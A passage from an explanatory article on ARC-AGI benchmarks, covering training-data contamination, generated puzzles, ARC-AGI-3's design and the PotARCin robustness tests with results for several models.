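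A hidden puzzle can still resemble thousands of public ones. Chollet and colleagues believe that the leading models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this broader sense, by accident or on purpose. Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the prompt represented the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC or its colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are ARC's own colour codes. The model had clearly been trained on ARC data, but Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much this helped.

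The foundation's report on ARC-AGI-3 describes how a developer could go further by having a model write new ARC-like puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then training it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most kinds of rule in the hidden set. Competition teams have openly used generated puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues put the number the 2025 winners needed in the hundreds of thousands.

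This is a weaker form of task contamination than with film reviews, because the exact rule of each hidden puzzle may still be new. Raventós and colleagues' small models could handle new linear rules after training on enough other linear rules, and a large model might learn a general method for grid puzzles in the same way. It would be generalising to new rules, but only within a familiar family. Its developers would have produced the skill by supplying enough training data, which is Chollet's original objection.

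Some ARC puzzles can be solved from their demonstrations alone. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that trains from random weights on one puzzle at a time. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Although the network had no earlier training, its designers knew the puzzle format and could build suitable assumptions into it.

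ARC-AGI-3 gives better evidence of generalisation because the foundation designed the private games to be unlike the 25 public ones. It also rejected games that were too similar to each other, using a test of whether one short program could solve both. The official leaderboard aims to exclude systems prepared specially for the games, but the foundation cannot inspect what companies train on. A company could have trained on its own imitations of the public games, and no one could tell from the scores alone.

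*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system whose learning is easier to trace. It uses an open model, never trains on the test games, and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses as it plays. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The system learned about each game by playing it, but Frieder designed the procedure for this kind of game, and some submissions used weights from additional reinforcement learning.

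The organisers of ARC Prize connect the rise with AI proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, which they think draw on the same abilities to set goals, plan and explore. Those proofs make it unlikely that practice on imitation games explains all of it. But computers can check answers in mathematics too, so developers can also train models intensively there. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that GPT-6 Astra's result is impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls the robustness of its ability the key open question and expects it to do best where answers can be verified.

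### Using a rule in more than one way

Beger and colleagues tested robustness within ARC. Someone who understands the grey-cell puzzle should be able to do more than fill in one test grid. Their benchmark, PotARCin, requires a model to use each puzzle's rule in five other ways, with a new prompt for each.

| Use | Example with the grey-cell puzzle |
|---|---|
| Define the rule | Write a program that colours each row by the position of its grey cell |
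| Classify | Judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes |
| Generate | Make up a new pair that follows the rule |
| Edit | Repair a pair in which one row has the wrong colour |
| Invert | Given a blue, a blue and a yellow row, find the input grid |

Beger and colleagues ran five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The models solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary test grids but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. The models also ranked differently on the further tests. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the ordinary grids and Kimi K2.5 only 63.4%, but they passed all five further tests on similar shares of the puzzles (37.6% and 38.6%).

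Part of the drop occurs because a model has to pass five tests instead of one, as with CL-bench's all-or-nothing scoring. To allow for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test and compared running five different tests with repeating one test five times. The different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and the repeated test did so in 20.2%. Without the generation test, the difference almost disappears, at 15.0% against 14.4%. There is therefore only weak evidence that varied tests find failures that repetition would miss.

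The researchers also found that models often contradicted rules they had stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21.1% of the time. This low rate is largely expected, since a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program, but the result does confirm that a model can write down the right rule and then fail to apply it.

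The largest drop came on 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, where no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time. The public puzzles were probably in the models' training data, so models should do somewhat worse on new ones. But the new puzzles were also harder, and the team estimated that their difficulty was between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Only two or three colleagues tried each new puzzle, and nobody measured how often people pass all five tests.

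The five models mostly ran at low reasoning effort, and they belong to the generation that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when that benchmark launched. Beger and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether the models that now solve nearly every ARC puzzle can also use the rules this flexibly.
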